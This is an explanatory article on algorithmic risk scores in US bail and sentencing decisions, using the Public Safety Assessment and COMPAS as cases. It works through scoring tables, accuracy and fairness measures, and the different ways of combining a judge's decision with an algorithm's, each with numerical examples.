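# Judges Who Decide With Algorithmic Advice: Decision Structures and the Problem of Assessing the Advice

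## How an algorithm's score reaches a judge

Many courts in the United States give judges an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to do things such as miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm, called a risk assessment instrument, is a formula or model that computes a score from facts about the person, chiefly age and criminal record. Judges consult these scores when setting bail and sentencing, and parole boards use them too. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from a criminal justice news site, nearly every state and the federal system have adopted risk assessment in some form. The phrase "judge in the loop" means that a human judge makes the decision with the algorithm's advice.

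### A bail hearing in Wisconsin

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes first appearance hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. The courtroom adjoined the jail. A commissioner (the county's title for the judicial officer who takes these hearings) presided, and one prosecutor, one public defender and an assessor (a court employee who prepared the scores) also attended. The arrestee appeared in person but usually did not address the court. Each case took three to seven minutes, and an afternoon's list had between 20 and 40 people.

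The commissioner chose between two kinds of bond. Under a signature bond, the arrestee paid nothing and went free on that charge. They owed a set sum only if they missed a hearing or broke some other term of the bond, and the county rarely tried to collect it. Under a cash bond, the arrestee had to deposit the money first, and a high amount might well mean jail until the case ended. The commissioner could also attach conditions such as GPS monitoring. Wisconsin law limited the cash to the amount needed to ensure the arrestee appeared in court, so in practice the decision depended mainly on whether the arrestee would come to the next hearing.

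Each morning the assessors took the jail's list of arrestees, searched state and national record databases, typed the results into a program and printed a report containing the algorithm's score. The two lawyers ordinarily got their copies minutes before the hearings began. The commissioner read the report alongside the charges and the sworn police statement before anyone argued for or against release, then let the lawyers speak and often asked them to explain why their own proposals differed from the report.

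Some courts have no hearing at this stage. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied four Utah counties where the judge made the first bail decision from an electronic file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The judge also ruled at that point on whether the police had probable cause for the arrest. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up and, in some cases, the score.

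### The Public Safety Assessment

Both places used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an instrument that the foundation Arnold Ventures paid researchers to build. The researchers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. Dozens of US jurisdictions now give judges PSA scores.

The PSA uses nine factors, all drawn from official records. They include age but not race or gender. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), issued by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports courts in using the PSA, bars staff from counting juvenile records or anything the person tells them in an interview. Some coding rules matter more than they might seem to, such as the rule that two violent convictions from a single incident count as two.

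Each factor adds points to one or more of three separate totals, which the initiative publishes in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
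| Prior felony conviction | 1 (no extra point if both kinds) | 1 | 1 (no extra point if both kinds) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed hearing in past two years | 2 (4 if two or more) | 1 (2 if two or more) | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The program then converts the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. For failure to appear, three or four points become a score of 4, and five or six become a 5. For new arrests, which can reach 13 points, five or six points become a 4, seven or eight become a 5, and anything higher becomes a 6. The third total produces only a yes-or-no "violence flag", which is raised at four points or more.

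For example, a 22-year-old arrested for a nonviolent offence might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. The failure-to-appear points are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which convert to a score of 4. The new-arrest points are 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, which convert to a score of 5. The violence total is 2, which is too low for a flag. *PSA Requirements* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, requires courts to show the judge the result for each of the nine factors and to keep the three scores separate. Anyone with the published tables can repeat the calculation.

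### From a score to a recommendation

In Dane County, a second set of rules, the Decision-Making Framework (DMF), turned the three scores into a recommendation for the judge. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for choosing a bond. The framework recommended a signature bond if both six-point scores were below 5, and cash bail otherwise. It also recommended cash bail, whatever the scores, if the case involved a violence flag, extradition or one of several serious violent charges. The 22-year-old above, with a 4 and a 5, would be recommended cash bail. A 23-year-old with the same record would have two fewer points for new arrests, score 4 and 4, and be recommended a signature bond.

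The PSA's points rest on data about what past defendants did. No data can show that the line belongs at 5 rather than 4 or 6, because that depends on how many missed hearings and new arrests a community will accept to keep a given number of people out of jail. Local officials make this choice. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, describes courts, public defenders and prosecutors agreeing on the recommendation for each combination of scores.

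The same scores lead to different results in different places. The violence flag that meant automatic cash bail in Dane County raises a defendant by one risk level in the New Orleans matrix, which was developed by the court's judicial officers and local stakeholders, according to Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). In the Arizona Judicial Branch's framework, the same flag produces the recommendation "If Released, Maximum Conditions Recommended". Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner who took most of the Dane County hearings liked the scores but doubted that the DMF was evidence-based. He suspected that it came out of a debate about community standards that there had been too little time to prepare for.

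A recommendation of cash bail also assumes that cash bail helps. The score estimates what a defendant will do without an intervention. As Imai and colleagues point out, it does not show how the same person would respond to one. Some high-scoring defendants would miss court either way. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* finds no adequate study in which payment before release improved court appearance or public safety.

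In 2018, Arnold Ventures itself replaced the DMF with a Release Conditions Matrix, which applies only after a judge has decided to release someone and matches the scores to levels of support and supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* recommends that early adopters do the same, and that they remove detention, money bail and automatic increases for serious charges from whatever matrix they use. None of these changes required altering the scoring formula.

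### COMPAS

The best-known instrument in the public debate is COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant). Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments manage their cases. Courts later used it for other decisions, including sentencing, as in *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin case about a defendant who could not examine how the software had scored him.

Equivant publishes little about how COMPAS works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, that outsiders who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a linear regression, in which each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. So COMPAS may be no more complicated than the PSA. But it has no published table, so a judge can't look up, as they can with the PSA, whether one birthday makes the difference between cash bail and a signature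 bond.

### How accurate the scores are

Suppose that an instrument gives ten defendants a probability of a new arrest, and that a court then releases all of them. (The example needs everyone released, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done outside.)

| Predicted probability | Defendants | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 2 |

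This instrument is perfectly calibrated because its predicted probabilities, one in five and three in five, match the rates of new arrest that follow. The base rate, the share of all defendants with a new arrest, is four in ten.

To act on the probabilities, somebody has to set a threshold above which a defendant counts as high risk. A threshold of 50 per cent flags the five people in the lower row. Two of them have no new arrest and are false positives, while the one person in the upper row who does have a new arrest is a false negative. If the court had detained exactly those above the threshold, three of its ten decisions would not have matched the defendant's conduct, a misclassification rate of 30 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent would produce no false positives but four false negatives, and one of 10 per cent would produce no false negatives but six false positives. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi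 call choosing a threshold a normative matter, not an empirical one, and the line at 5 in Dane County is the same kind of choice. They also warn against using plain accuracy as a measure, because where fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Researchers therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on the threshold, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with a tie counting as half. The example contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The instrument orders 12 of them correctly, ties on 10 and orders 2 incorrectly, so the AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect instrument would give 1.

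Real instruments do about as well as this toy one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. Given the scores of two defendants, only one of whom went on to miss court or have a new arrest, someone who picked the higher score and tossed a coin for ties would be right 64 to 73 times in 100. Values for nine sentencing instruments range more widely, from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.82, but the range narrows to between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies found averages of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. These instruments have some predictive power, but it is modest for a decision about a person's liberty.

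The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the instrument in the example had given probabilities of 40 and 80 per cent instead of 20 and 60, its AUC would still be 0.71, but every probability would be too high. Few validation studies report calibration, according to the same review, and a judge who sees a category without a percentage may guess the risk badly. The federal courts' pretrial instrument sorts people into five levels, and The Appeal reports that fewer than 20 per cent of people at the highest level face a new charge while on release. A judge who knew only that there were five levels might assume that level 5 meant a risk of 80 to 100 per cent. A county that adopts the PSA has to collect its own results to learn what the scores correspond to locally.

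Two of the PSA's three outcomes are arrests, which are also an imperfect measure of crime because police miss some crimes and arrest some innocent people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed hearings more, because courts record missed hearings themselves and the records depend less on how heavily police patrol an area.

### Error rates in different groups

An instrument can make different mistakes about different groups. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and followed their records for two years. They found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as it did white defendants, and that it wrongly labelled white defendants as low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe,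 the company that developed COMPAS, disputed the analysis and replied that Black and white defendants with high scores were about equally likely to be arrested again.

Both findings can be true at once. Let the ten defendants in the table be one group, and add a second group of fifteen. Ten of them score 20 per cent, and two of those ten have a new arrest. The other five score 60 per cent, and three of them have a new arrest. A given score means the same thing in both groups, which is the property Northpointe defended. But at the 50 per cent threshold, the false positives are 2 of the 6 people without a new arrest in the first group and 2 of the 10 in the second. These rates differ because the base rates differ, at 40 per cent in the first group and 33 per cent in the second. Except in unusual circumstances, such as equal base rates, no instrument can satisfy both standards of fairness, so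 a court that uses one has to decide which inequality it considers worse.

### What the judge knows and the algorithm does not

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a short notation to describe the algorithm's and the judge's predictions. The outcome, such as a missed hearing, is *Y*. The algorithm predicts it from recorded facts *X*, such as age, charges and past convictions, so its prediction is *f*(*X*). The judge's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is private information available to the judge but unavailable to the algorithm, and *ε* is noise. This noise consists of striking cues that carry little or no information, along with influences such as fatigue.

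In Dane County, *X* was on the printout. *U* could include what the public defender said about the arrestee's job, family and years in the county, or a detail in the police statement. In Utah, where nobody spoke, *U* was limited to what the judge could find in the file. What belongs in *U* also depends on the instrument, since some instruments use employment and family as inputs but the PSA does not. The commissioner also had only a few minutes to tell information from noise. An arrestee's expression of remorse, for example, is part of *U* if remorseful people really do return to court more often, and otherwise part of *ε*.

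The notation separates three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the tool predicts accurately, that is, whether *f*(*X*) comes close to *Y*. The AUC figures address only this question. The second is whether the tool predicts better than judges do, which depends on whether *U* improves the judge's predictions more than *ε* worsens them, and on how consistently the tool and the judge use *X*. The third is whether judges decide better when they have the tool. This calls for comparing judges' decisions with and without the score, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) did in a randomised trial in Dane County.

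A tool with a respectable AUC may still predict no better than an experienced judge. Even if it predicts better, it may change nothing if judges ignore it, or do harm if they follow it in cases where their private information was right. Judges also decide on grounds other than prediction, such as retribution and deterrence in sentencing, so a decision that departs from the score is not necessarily a mistaken forecast.

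## Ways to combine a human decision with an algorithm's

In Dane County, the commissioner received the algorithm's advice and then made the decision. A court could combine the two differently, and its decisions could change a good deal even if neither the human nor the algorithm became more skilled. In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) describe the main arrangements open to a firm. It can delegate a decision entirely to an algorithm, use a human and an algorithm in sequence, with either going first, or combine their separate answers by a rule into an aggregated decision.

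### Five factors

Shrestha and colleagues base their scheme on a comparison of human and algorithmic decisions across five factors. Carpanese (2025) explains these factors in *A Contingent Approach to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a management thesis that reviews several such schemes. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to bail in Dane County.

| Factor | Meaning | In a bail hearing |
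|---|---|---|
| Specificity of the search space | How exactly somebody must define the possible options | Exact for the type of bond, looser for its conditions |
| Interpretability | Whether people can understand how and why the decision came about | High for the PSA's points; the commissioner can also give reasons |
| Number of alternatives | How many options there are to compare | Two types of bond, with various amounts and conditions |
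| Speed | How quickly the decision must come | Three to seven minutes a case |
| Replicability | Whether the same facts would produce the same result again | Complete for the PSA, uncertain for a commissioner |

Algorithms help most when there are many options, when delay does harm, or when the same facts should always produce the same answer. Only the last clearly applies to bail. The PSA gives identical scores to people with identical records, while commissioners may vary in strictness from one to another and from day to day.

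None of the five factors concerns what information the human and the algorithm each have. This gap matters when the scheme is applied to courts instead of firms, because a judge's private information is one of the main reasons to have a judge look at the case.

### Full delegation

Under full delegation, the algorithm decides and nobody reviews the individual case. Carpanese reports that Shrestha and colleagues consider this useful when the options are specific but numerous, speed is critical, replicable results are desirable, and an accurate prediction matters more than an intelligible one. Examples include fraud detection and dynamic pricing, in which software keeps adjusting what a shop charges. In both, the firm can state exactly what the software should maximise, and waiting for a human would cause a critical delay.

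Bail decisions meet few of these conditions. The commissioner has a few options and a few minutes to choose among them, and a person who is going to jail has a strong claim to know why. People also disagree about what the software should maximise.

Researchers can simulate delegation by replacing every human decision in a set of past cases with the algorithm's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a tentative simulation by Stevenson and Doleac for Virginia, where an instrument recommends some offenders for diversion from prison. Following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and lowered incarceration, but slightly increased recidivism. The legislature might well have accepted that trade-off, since it had introduced the instrument mainly to keep low-risk people out of prison. In a comparison with the decisions of unaided judges, the PSA's recommendations did worse,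 because following them would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. The effect of delegation therefore depends largely on the policy rule behind the recommendations.

A court can also delegate its decisions to an algorithm without choosing to. If a judge follows every recommendation, the algorithm in effect decides every case, even though the judge signs the orders.

### The algorithm first, then the judge

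In a typical AI-to-human sequence, the algorithm filters a large set of options and a human chooses from the remainder. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti, Shrestha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of hiring, where software screens the applications and people interview the shortlist. This suits decisions with more options than a person could examine. Carpanese explains that it is slower and less replicable than full delegation, but easier to interpret. Its particular danger is that the filter may remove a good candidate before a human sees them.

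Filtering can work well. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues) describes earlier systems for classification tasks that adjust how much choice an expert has. Experts using these systems predicted more accurately than either the experts or the software alone, and the paper reports that the same principle extends to tasks involving a series of decisions. The experts do not need to work out when to trust the software, because the system's design determines how much choice they have.

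A bail score does none of this filtering. The commissioner in Dane County saw every arrestee on the list and could still choose any bond or condition the law allowed after seeing the score. The court therefore avoids the danger of the hidden candidate, but it also loses the main benefit of filtering, which is that the human has a smaller problem to solve. The commissioner has the same decision to make as before, and must also take the score into account and work out alone when to trust it.

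A court would have a true filter if, for example, an algorithm released every low-scoring arrestee before the hearing and sent only the others to the commissioner. The commissioner could then spend longer on each hearing. But someone whose police report contained an explicit threat against a witness could get a low score and go home before any judge read the report.

Whether the court shows the judge a score or a recommendation also matters. Carpanese describes a scheme by the organisation scholar Phanish Puranam that classifies arrangements by whether the human and the algorithm perform the same task or different ones. With a score alone, the algorithm predicts and the judge decides what to do about the prediction. With a recommendation, both choose between release and cash bail, first the algorithm and then the judge. Carpanese warns that people who repeat a task after the algorithm may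 rely too heavily on its answer. Yet in a survey by Jain, Garg and Khera that she cites, people reported the least trust in the AI under this arrangement.

### The judge first, then the algorithm

In a human-to-AI sequence, a person selects a few options and the algorithm evaluates them. Carpanese says this structure suits cases where people can confidently name a few good options but would have to process a lot of data to compare them. How interpretable the result is depends on whether a person reviews it afterwards. That review takes more time and makes the outcome less replicable.

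A commissioner might, for example, find either text-message reminders or weekly supervision acceptable and let an algorithm choose the one more likely to bring the defendant back to court. The PSA predicts conduct without any intervention, so the county would need an instrument built from data on how different people respond to each option. The county would also have to accept that the algorithm makes the final choice, so this arrangement would no longer keep a judge in the loop. In a version that gives the algorithm less power, the judge decides first, then sees the score and may reconsider.

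Carpanese adds that an algorithm that builds on human work can amplify the biases in that work. Existing bail scores can have this problem even though the judge decides last, because their inputs include a police officer's decision to arrest, a prosecutor's choice of charge and the sentences that earlier judges imposed. If officers stop people more readily in one neighbourhood than in another, the scores the commissioner sees can reflect that difference.

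### Separate answers and a rule

In an aggregated decision, each party gives its own answer, and a rule such as a majority vote or a weighted average produces the outcome. Carpanese takes an example from Shrestha and colleagues, the Hong Kong venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures, which gave an algorithm called VITAL a place on its board in 2014. According to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, VITAL was to be the sixth member and to vote on whether to invest in a given company. VITAL handled quantitative data, while the human directors considered matters such as ethics and reputation.

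Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, thought VITAL's vote was a gimmick. The law review article *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* reports that he saw no difference between giving VITAL a vote and having a board vote on an algorithm's suggestion. There is a difference, though perhaps a small one in that boardroom, because a suggestion has an effect only if it changes a director's mind, while VITAL's vote could turn a three-to-two majority among the five humans into a tie without changing anyone's mind.

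With only one judge and one algorithm, there is no majority when they disagree, so a court would need a rule for those cases. It could detain a defendant only if both flag the person as likely to offend, or it could detain if either does. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) connects these rules to the work of the economists Sah and Stiglitz, who called an organisation that needs every approval a hierarchy and one that needs a single approval a polyarchy. The paper studies another rule, in which a second human, also judging the case independently, settles any disagreement.

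This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of each rule. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would offend if released. The algorithm flags 70 per cent of these 200 and 30 per cent of the other 800. The judge, working without the algorithm's answer, flags 60 per cent of the first group and 25 per cent of the second. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one about a defendant makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The second judge has the same error rates as the first and also errs independently.

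| Who decides | Right detentions | Wrong detentions | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 140 | 240 | 30% |
| Judge alone | 120 | 200 | 28% |
| Detain only if both flag | 84 | 60 | 17.6% |
| Detain if either flags | 176 | 380 | 40.4% |
| Second judge settles disagreements | 139 | 140 | 20.1% |

Because the errors are independent, the rates multiply. The judge and the algorithm both flag 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of the people who would offend, but only 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5 per cent of those who would not. Compared with the judge alone, requiring two flags avoids 140 wrong detentions but gives up 36 right ones. Detaining on either flag increases both right and wrong detentions, missing only 24 of the 200 people who would offend but detaining nearly half of the 800 who would not.

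The two-flag rule changes the result partly because it is stricter and partly because it adds a second opinion. Raising the algorithm's threshold would provide only the strictness. Suppose that the algorithm's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for each group of defendants. If the court raised the threshold until the algorithm wrongly detained only 60 people, the algorithm would rightly detain about 70, compared with 84 under the two-flag rule, so the second opinion accounts for about 14 right detentions.

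The misclassification rate treats an offence and a needless detention as equally bad, so it is not enough to determine which rule is best. Releasing all 1,000 defendants would misclassify 20 per cent of them, fewer than the algorithm or the judge alone. If the court considers an offence at least about one and a half times as bad as a needless detention, the second judge does better than the two-flag rule. Detaining on either flag does best only if an offence is at least six or seven times as bad. Using a second judge also takes more time, since in this example the first judge and the algorithm disagree about 412 of the 1,000 defendants.

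### Why a second opinion can help when neither is better

The judge and the algorithm in the example are about equally good on their own, and neither is very good. A firm that divides work by specialisation would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Choudhary and colleagues argue that such cases may still suit what they call an ensemble, in which the human and the algorithm perform the same prediction task separately and a rule combines their results.

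Part of their argument is the identity that a crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the diversity of their predictions. Diversity is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 40 per cent, the algorithm estimates 30 and the judge 44. The squared errors are 100 and 16, which average 58. The mean estimate is 37, and each estimate is 7 points from it, so the diversity is 49. The squared error of the combined estimate is 58 − 49 = 9, smaller than the algorithm's or the judge's.

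This result depended on the errors being in opposite directions. If the algorithm had estimated 50 and the judge 60, the combined estimate of 55 would have been worse than the algorithm's. When members disagree, averaging always beats the average member, but it may not beat the best one. Choudhary and colleagues therefore treat diversity as necessary but not sufficient. They also require each party to be a "weak learner", meaning it predicts at least slightly better than chance.

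Diversity can come from different ways of reasoning or from different data. Choudhary and colleagues separate data that an algorithm can use from data that only the human has, such as an impression from a job interview. This matches the distinction between recorded facts *X* and private information *U*. They expect an ensemble of human and algorithm to do best when both kinds of data support better-than-chance predictions. If only the human's data are useful, the algorithm's predictions are no better than guesses. If only the recorded data are useful, then in theory some algorithm can match or beat any human, because theorems guarantee that a suitable neural network exists, given enough data and computing power.

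The PSA is a table of points that falls far short of that theoretical network, so a judge might improve on it even without private information. The table counts a missed hearing the same whether the defendant fled the state or went to the wrong building, and a judge who can find out which it was may use the fact better. Still, Choudhary and colleagues' argument depends mostly on *U*. The AUC figures for pretrial instruments show that the algorithm meets its half of the condition. The judge meets the other half if what the judge learns at a seven-minute hearing is information rather than noise, which the theory cannot establish. Choudhary and colleagues present their proposal as a design for organisations to try, and could not point to widespread use of it.

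One conclusion from this research is that an organisation replacing one of two people with an algorithm should not necessarily keep the more accurate person. The less accurate person may be more useful if their mistakes differ more from the algorithm's.

### When the errors overlap

The gains in the table disappear if the judge copies the algorithm. The judge then flags the same 140 and 240 people as the algorithm, so "both flag" and "either flags" describe the same group. Every rule for combining the two answers gives the algorithm's result, even though two parties have officially examined each case.

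Partial copying removes part of the gain. If the judge copies the algorithm in a random half of the cases and judges independently in the rest, requiring two flags produces 112 right detentions and 150 wrong ones, and the misclassification rate rises from 17.6 to 23.8 per cent. An observer would have trouble noticing the change from the judge's own record, which would show 130 right detentions and 220 wrong ones, close to the original 120 and 200.

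The same thing happens when a court averages two probabilities. Suppose that neither party tends to estimate too high or too low overall. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of their errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors. The variance of the averaged error is

(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + 2*r*·*s*₁·*s*₂) / 4

If each party's typical error is 10 percentage points and the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the variance of the average is 200 / 4 = 50, and its typical error is the square root of 50, or 7.1 points. At *r* = 0.8 the variance is 360 / 4 = 90 and the typical error is 9.5 points, so averaging reduces the error by only half a point, and at *r* = 1 it doesn't reduce the error at all.

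Correlation also affects how accurate the second party must be for averaging to help. If the first party's typical error is 10 points and the two parties' errors are unrelated, averaging still helps when the second party's typical error is as large as 17 points. At *r* = 0.8, that limit falls to about 11 points. Averaging in a judge who is somewhat less accurate than the algorithm could therefore reduce error if the judge decides independently, but increase it if the score strongly influences the judge.

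A judge and an algorithm that read the same criminal record will inevitably tend to be wrong about the same people. In the six datasets that Berger and colleagues examine in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, human and machine decisions agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Showing the judge the score first increases this correlation. The commissioner in Dane County read the algorithm's report before either lawyer had spoken, and so already had a score in mind when they did. This order can destroy the independence on which the gain from combining decisions depends, even if the commissioner sincerely tries to form a separate view.

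Choudhary and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to show the person or the algorithm the other's answer first, and suggest that a different person combine the two answers. They also see an accidental benefit in algorithms that people cannot fully explain. Someone who does not know how the algorithm produced its answer is less likely to start approaching problems the same way, so the two continue to make different mistakes. For a court, however, the same opacity makes a score hard to assess.

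### Advice compared with a rule

Giving the judge advice has an advantage over every mechanical rule because the judge can treat different disagreements differently. In the example of the 1,000 defendants, a judge who formed a view, saw the algorithm's answer and always knew which of the two was right would go wrong only where both were wrong. This judge would make 176 right detentions and 60 wrong ones, a far better result than any other arrangement in the example produces.

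Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, measured how far real people fall short of this. They reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on topics ranging from skin cancer to fake news, and compared people who received an AI's advice with the rule in which a second human settles disagreements. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

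The results differed because the two methods handled disagreement differently. When the AI contradicted a person and was right, the person adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while an independent second human agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of such cases. When the AI contradicted a person and was wrong, the person kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second human rejected the AI's error in only 47 per cent of cases. The rule did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. With a less accurate algorithm, advice could do better.

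If the judge in the example responded to advice at those average rates, she would make 132 right detentions and 188 wrong ones. That is better than 120 and 200, but far from 176 and 60, and well short of the 139 and 140 that a second judge achieves. The example overstates the second judge's results, however, by assuming complete independence. The 47 per cent figure suggests that real people often share the machine's mistakes.

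One of the ten datasets concerns rearrest, but its setting only loosely resembles a court. Laypeople recruited online read short profiles of offenders from Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be arrested again, with advice from a model that was right 67 per cent of the time. They made a first prediction before seeing the model's, so the data cannot show what happens when people see the score first. Because they had only short profiles to read, they also had little private information, which is the main thing a judge is supposed to add.

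That may also help to explain why, in all six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the machine alone was more accurate than a combination of human and machine. In the combination, a human and a machine each decide, and a second human settles any disagreement. One of the datasets covers 1,000 defendants from the COMPAS data that ProPublica collected. On that dataset, the combination was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three humans and needed 44 per cent fewer human decisions. Where people have nothing to add to the recorded facts, combining their answers with the machine's can make its predictions worse. In a court, the case for combining the two on grounds of accuracy depends on the judge knowing something that the algorithm does not and recognising when it matters.

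## What a judge can check in a score and what stays out of reach

A judge who receives advice can do better than a mechanical rule only if the judge can tell when the advice is wrong. For a risk score, this involves four questions, each requiring different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Whether a judge has it at the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs correct? | Court and jail records from every place where the defendant has a history | Partly, and the lawyers can help |
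| Does the tool predict well in this court? | A study of what released local defendants did, score by score | Only if the county has done one and passed on the results |
| Does the score fit this defendant? | Facts that the tool leaves out, and data on how much they change the risk | Some of the facts, almost never the data |
| Does the prediction matter to the legal question? | The statute, and a definition of the predicted outcome | Usually |

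### Errors in the inputs

A judge can check a score's inputs without knowing statistics, but errors can still go unnoticed. ABC7 News describes a San Francisco case in which the judge, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer all saw the PSA results for a man facing firearms charges. The form recorded that he had never served a sentence, but he had spent three months in jail for violating probation after a burglary conviction in San Mateo. A prior sentence to incarceration adds two points to the PSA's new-arrest total. *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* reports that the tool would have recommended holding him if staff had entered the jail term. The judge released him with conditions. Five days later, police say, he robbed and murdered a 71-year-old man.

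To catch the mistake, somebody had to compare the form with records from another county. The defendant presumably knew he had been to jail, but he had no reason to mention an error in his favour. Only the prosecutor had both a motive to check and access to the records. When an error makes the score too high, the defence has a motive to check, but in a court like Dane County's the defence lawyer gets the report minutes before the hearing.

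### Accuracy in this court

A tool that works well elsewhere can mislead a judge here, because the meaning of a score depends on the base rate. Take a tool that flags 60 per cent of the people who would commit a violent offence if released and 20 per cent of everyone else. Its AUC is 0.70, which is typical of real pretrial instruments. If 5 per cent of defendants would commit a violent offence, the results for 1,000 defendants are:

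| | Would offend violently | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 190 | 220 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 220 people the tool flags, 30 (13.6 per cent) commit a violent offence. A judge who has heard that the tool identifies 60 per cent of violent offenders might easily think that a flagged defendant has a 60 per cent chance of committing a violent offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this mistake, the base-rate fallacy, among the errors that judges have made in experiments with written cases. A flagged person is still about five times as likely to offend violently as an unflagged one (13.6 per cent against 2.6), but a judge who detained everyone with a flag would be wrong in roughly six cases out of seven.

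Before the flag, the odds of a violent offence are 1 to 19. The tool flags future offenders three times as often as other people, so a flag multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 19, which is 3 chances in 22, or about 14 per cent. The same flag, on an identical printout, would mean a 43 per cent chance in a court where the base rate was 20 per cent, and a 3 per cent chance where it was 1 per cent.

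Actual rates of violence can be very low. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* quotes figures for Cook County, Illinois, from the director of a local bail fund. The rearrest rate was 1 per cent among people with the PSA's violence flag and 0.5 per cent among people without it. These figures can cover only people who were out of jail, some perhaps under supervision, so they may understate what the flag would predict if everyone went free. Even so, a commissioner who sees the word "violence" on a report is unlikely to guess that the rate is as low as 1 per cent.

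Only a local study can supply the right number. San Francisco adopted the PSA in May 2016 and has such a study, California Policy Lab's *Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in San Francisco*. A judge can ask whether the county has one, but can't conduct one as part of deciding a case.

### Fit with this defendant

A judge can check that the defendant belongs to the population the tool was made for. In *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) limits the PSA to adults who have been arrested and booked into jail and whose cases are still open. Even within that population, the score can be more accurate for some people than for others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that tools that ignore gender, as the PSA does, may overestimate women's risk, because women reoffend less than men with similar records.

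Adjusting for an individual's circumstances is harder. Suppose that 30 per cent of local defendants with a certain score miss court, and that one of them has a steady job and a sister who has promised to drive him to the hearing. Both facts seem to lower his risk, but the judge has no way to know whether it falls to 28 per cent or to 10. The 30 per cent figure already includes some defendants who had jobs and similar help.

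Facts that the tool has already used need different treatment, because a judge who adjusts the score for them is double counting. Suppose that people without a prior conviction have a 20 per cent risk of a new arrest, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that a conviction doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a risk of 33 per cent. The tool reports 33 per cent for a defendant with a conviction. If the judge then reads the criminal record and doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 50 per cent, although the judge has learned nothing new. This mistake is easy to make when the score and the record arrive in the same bundle.

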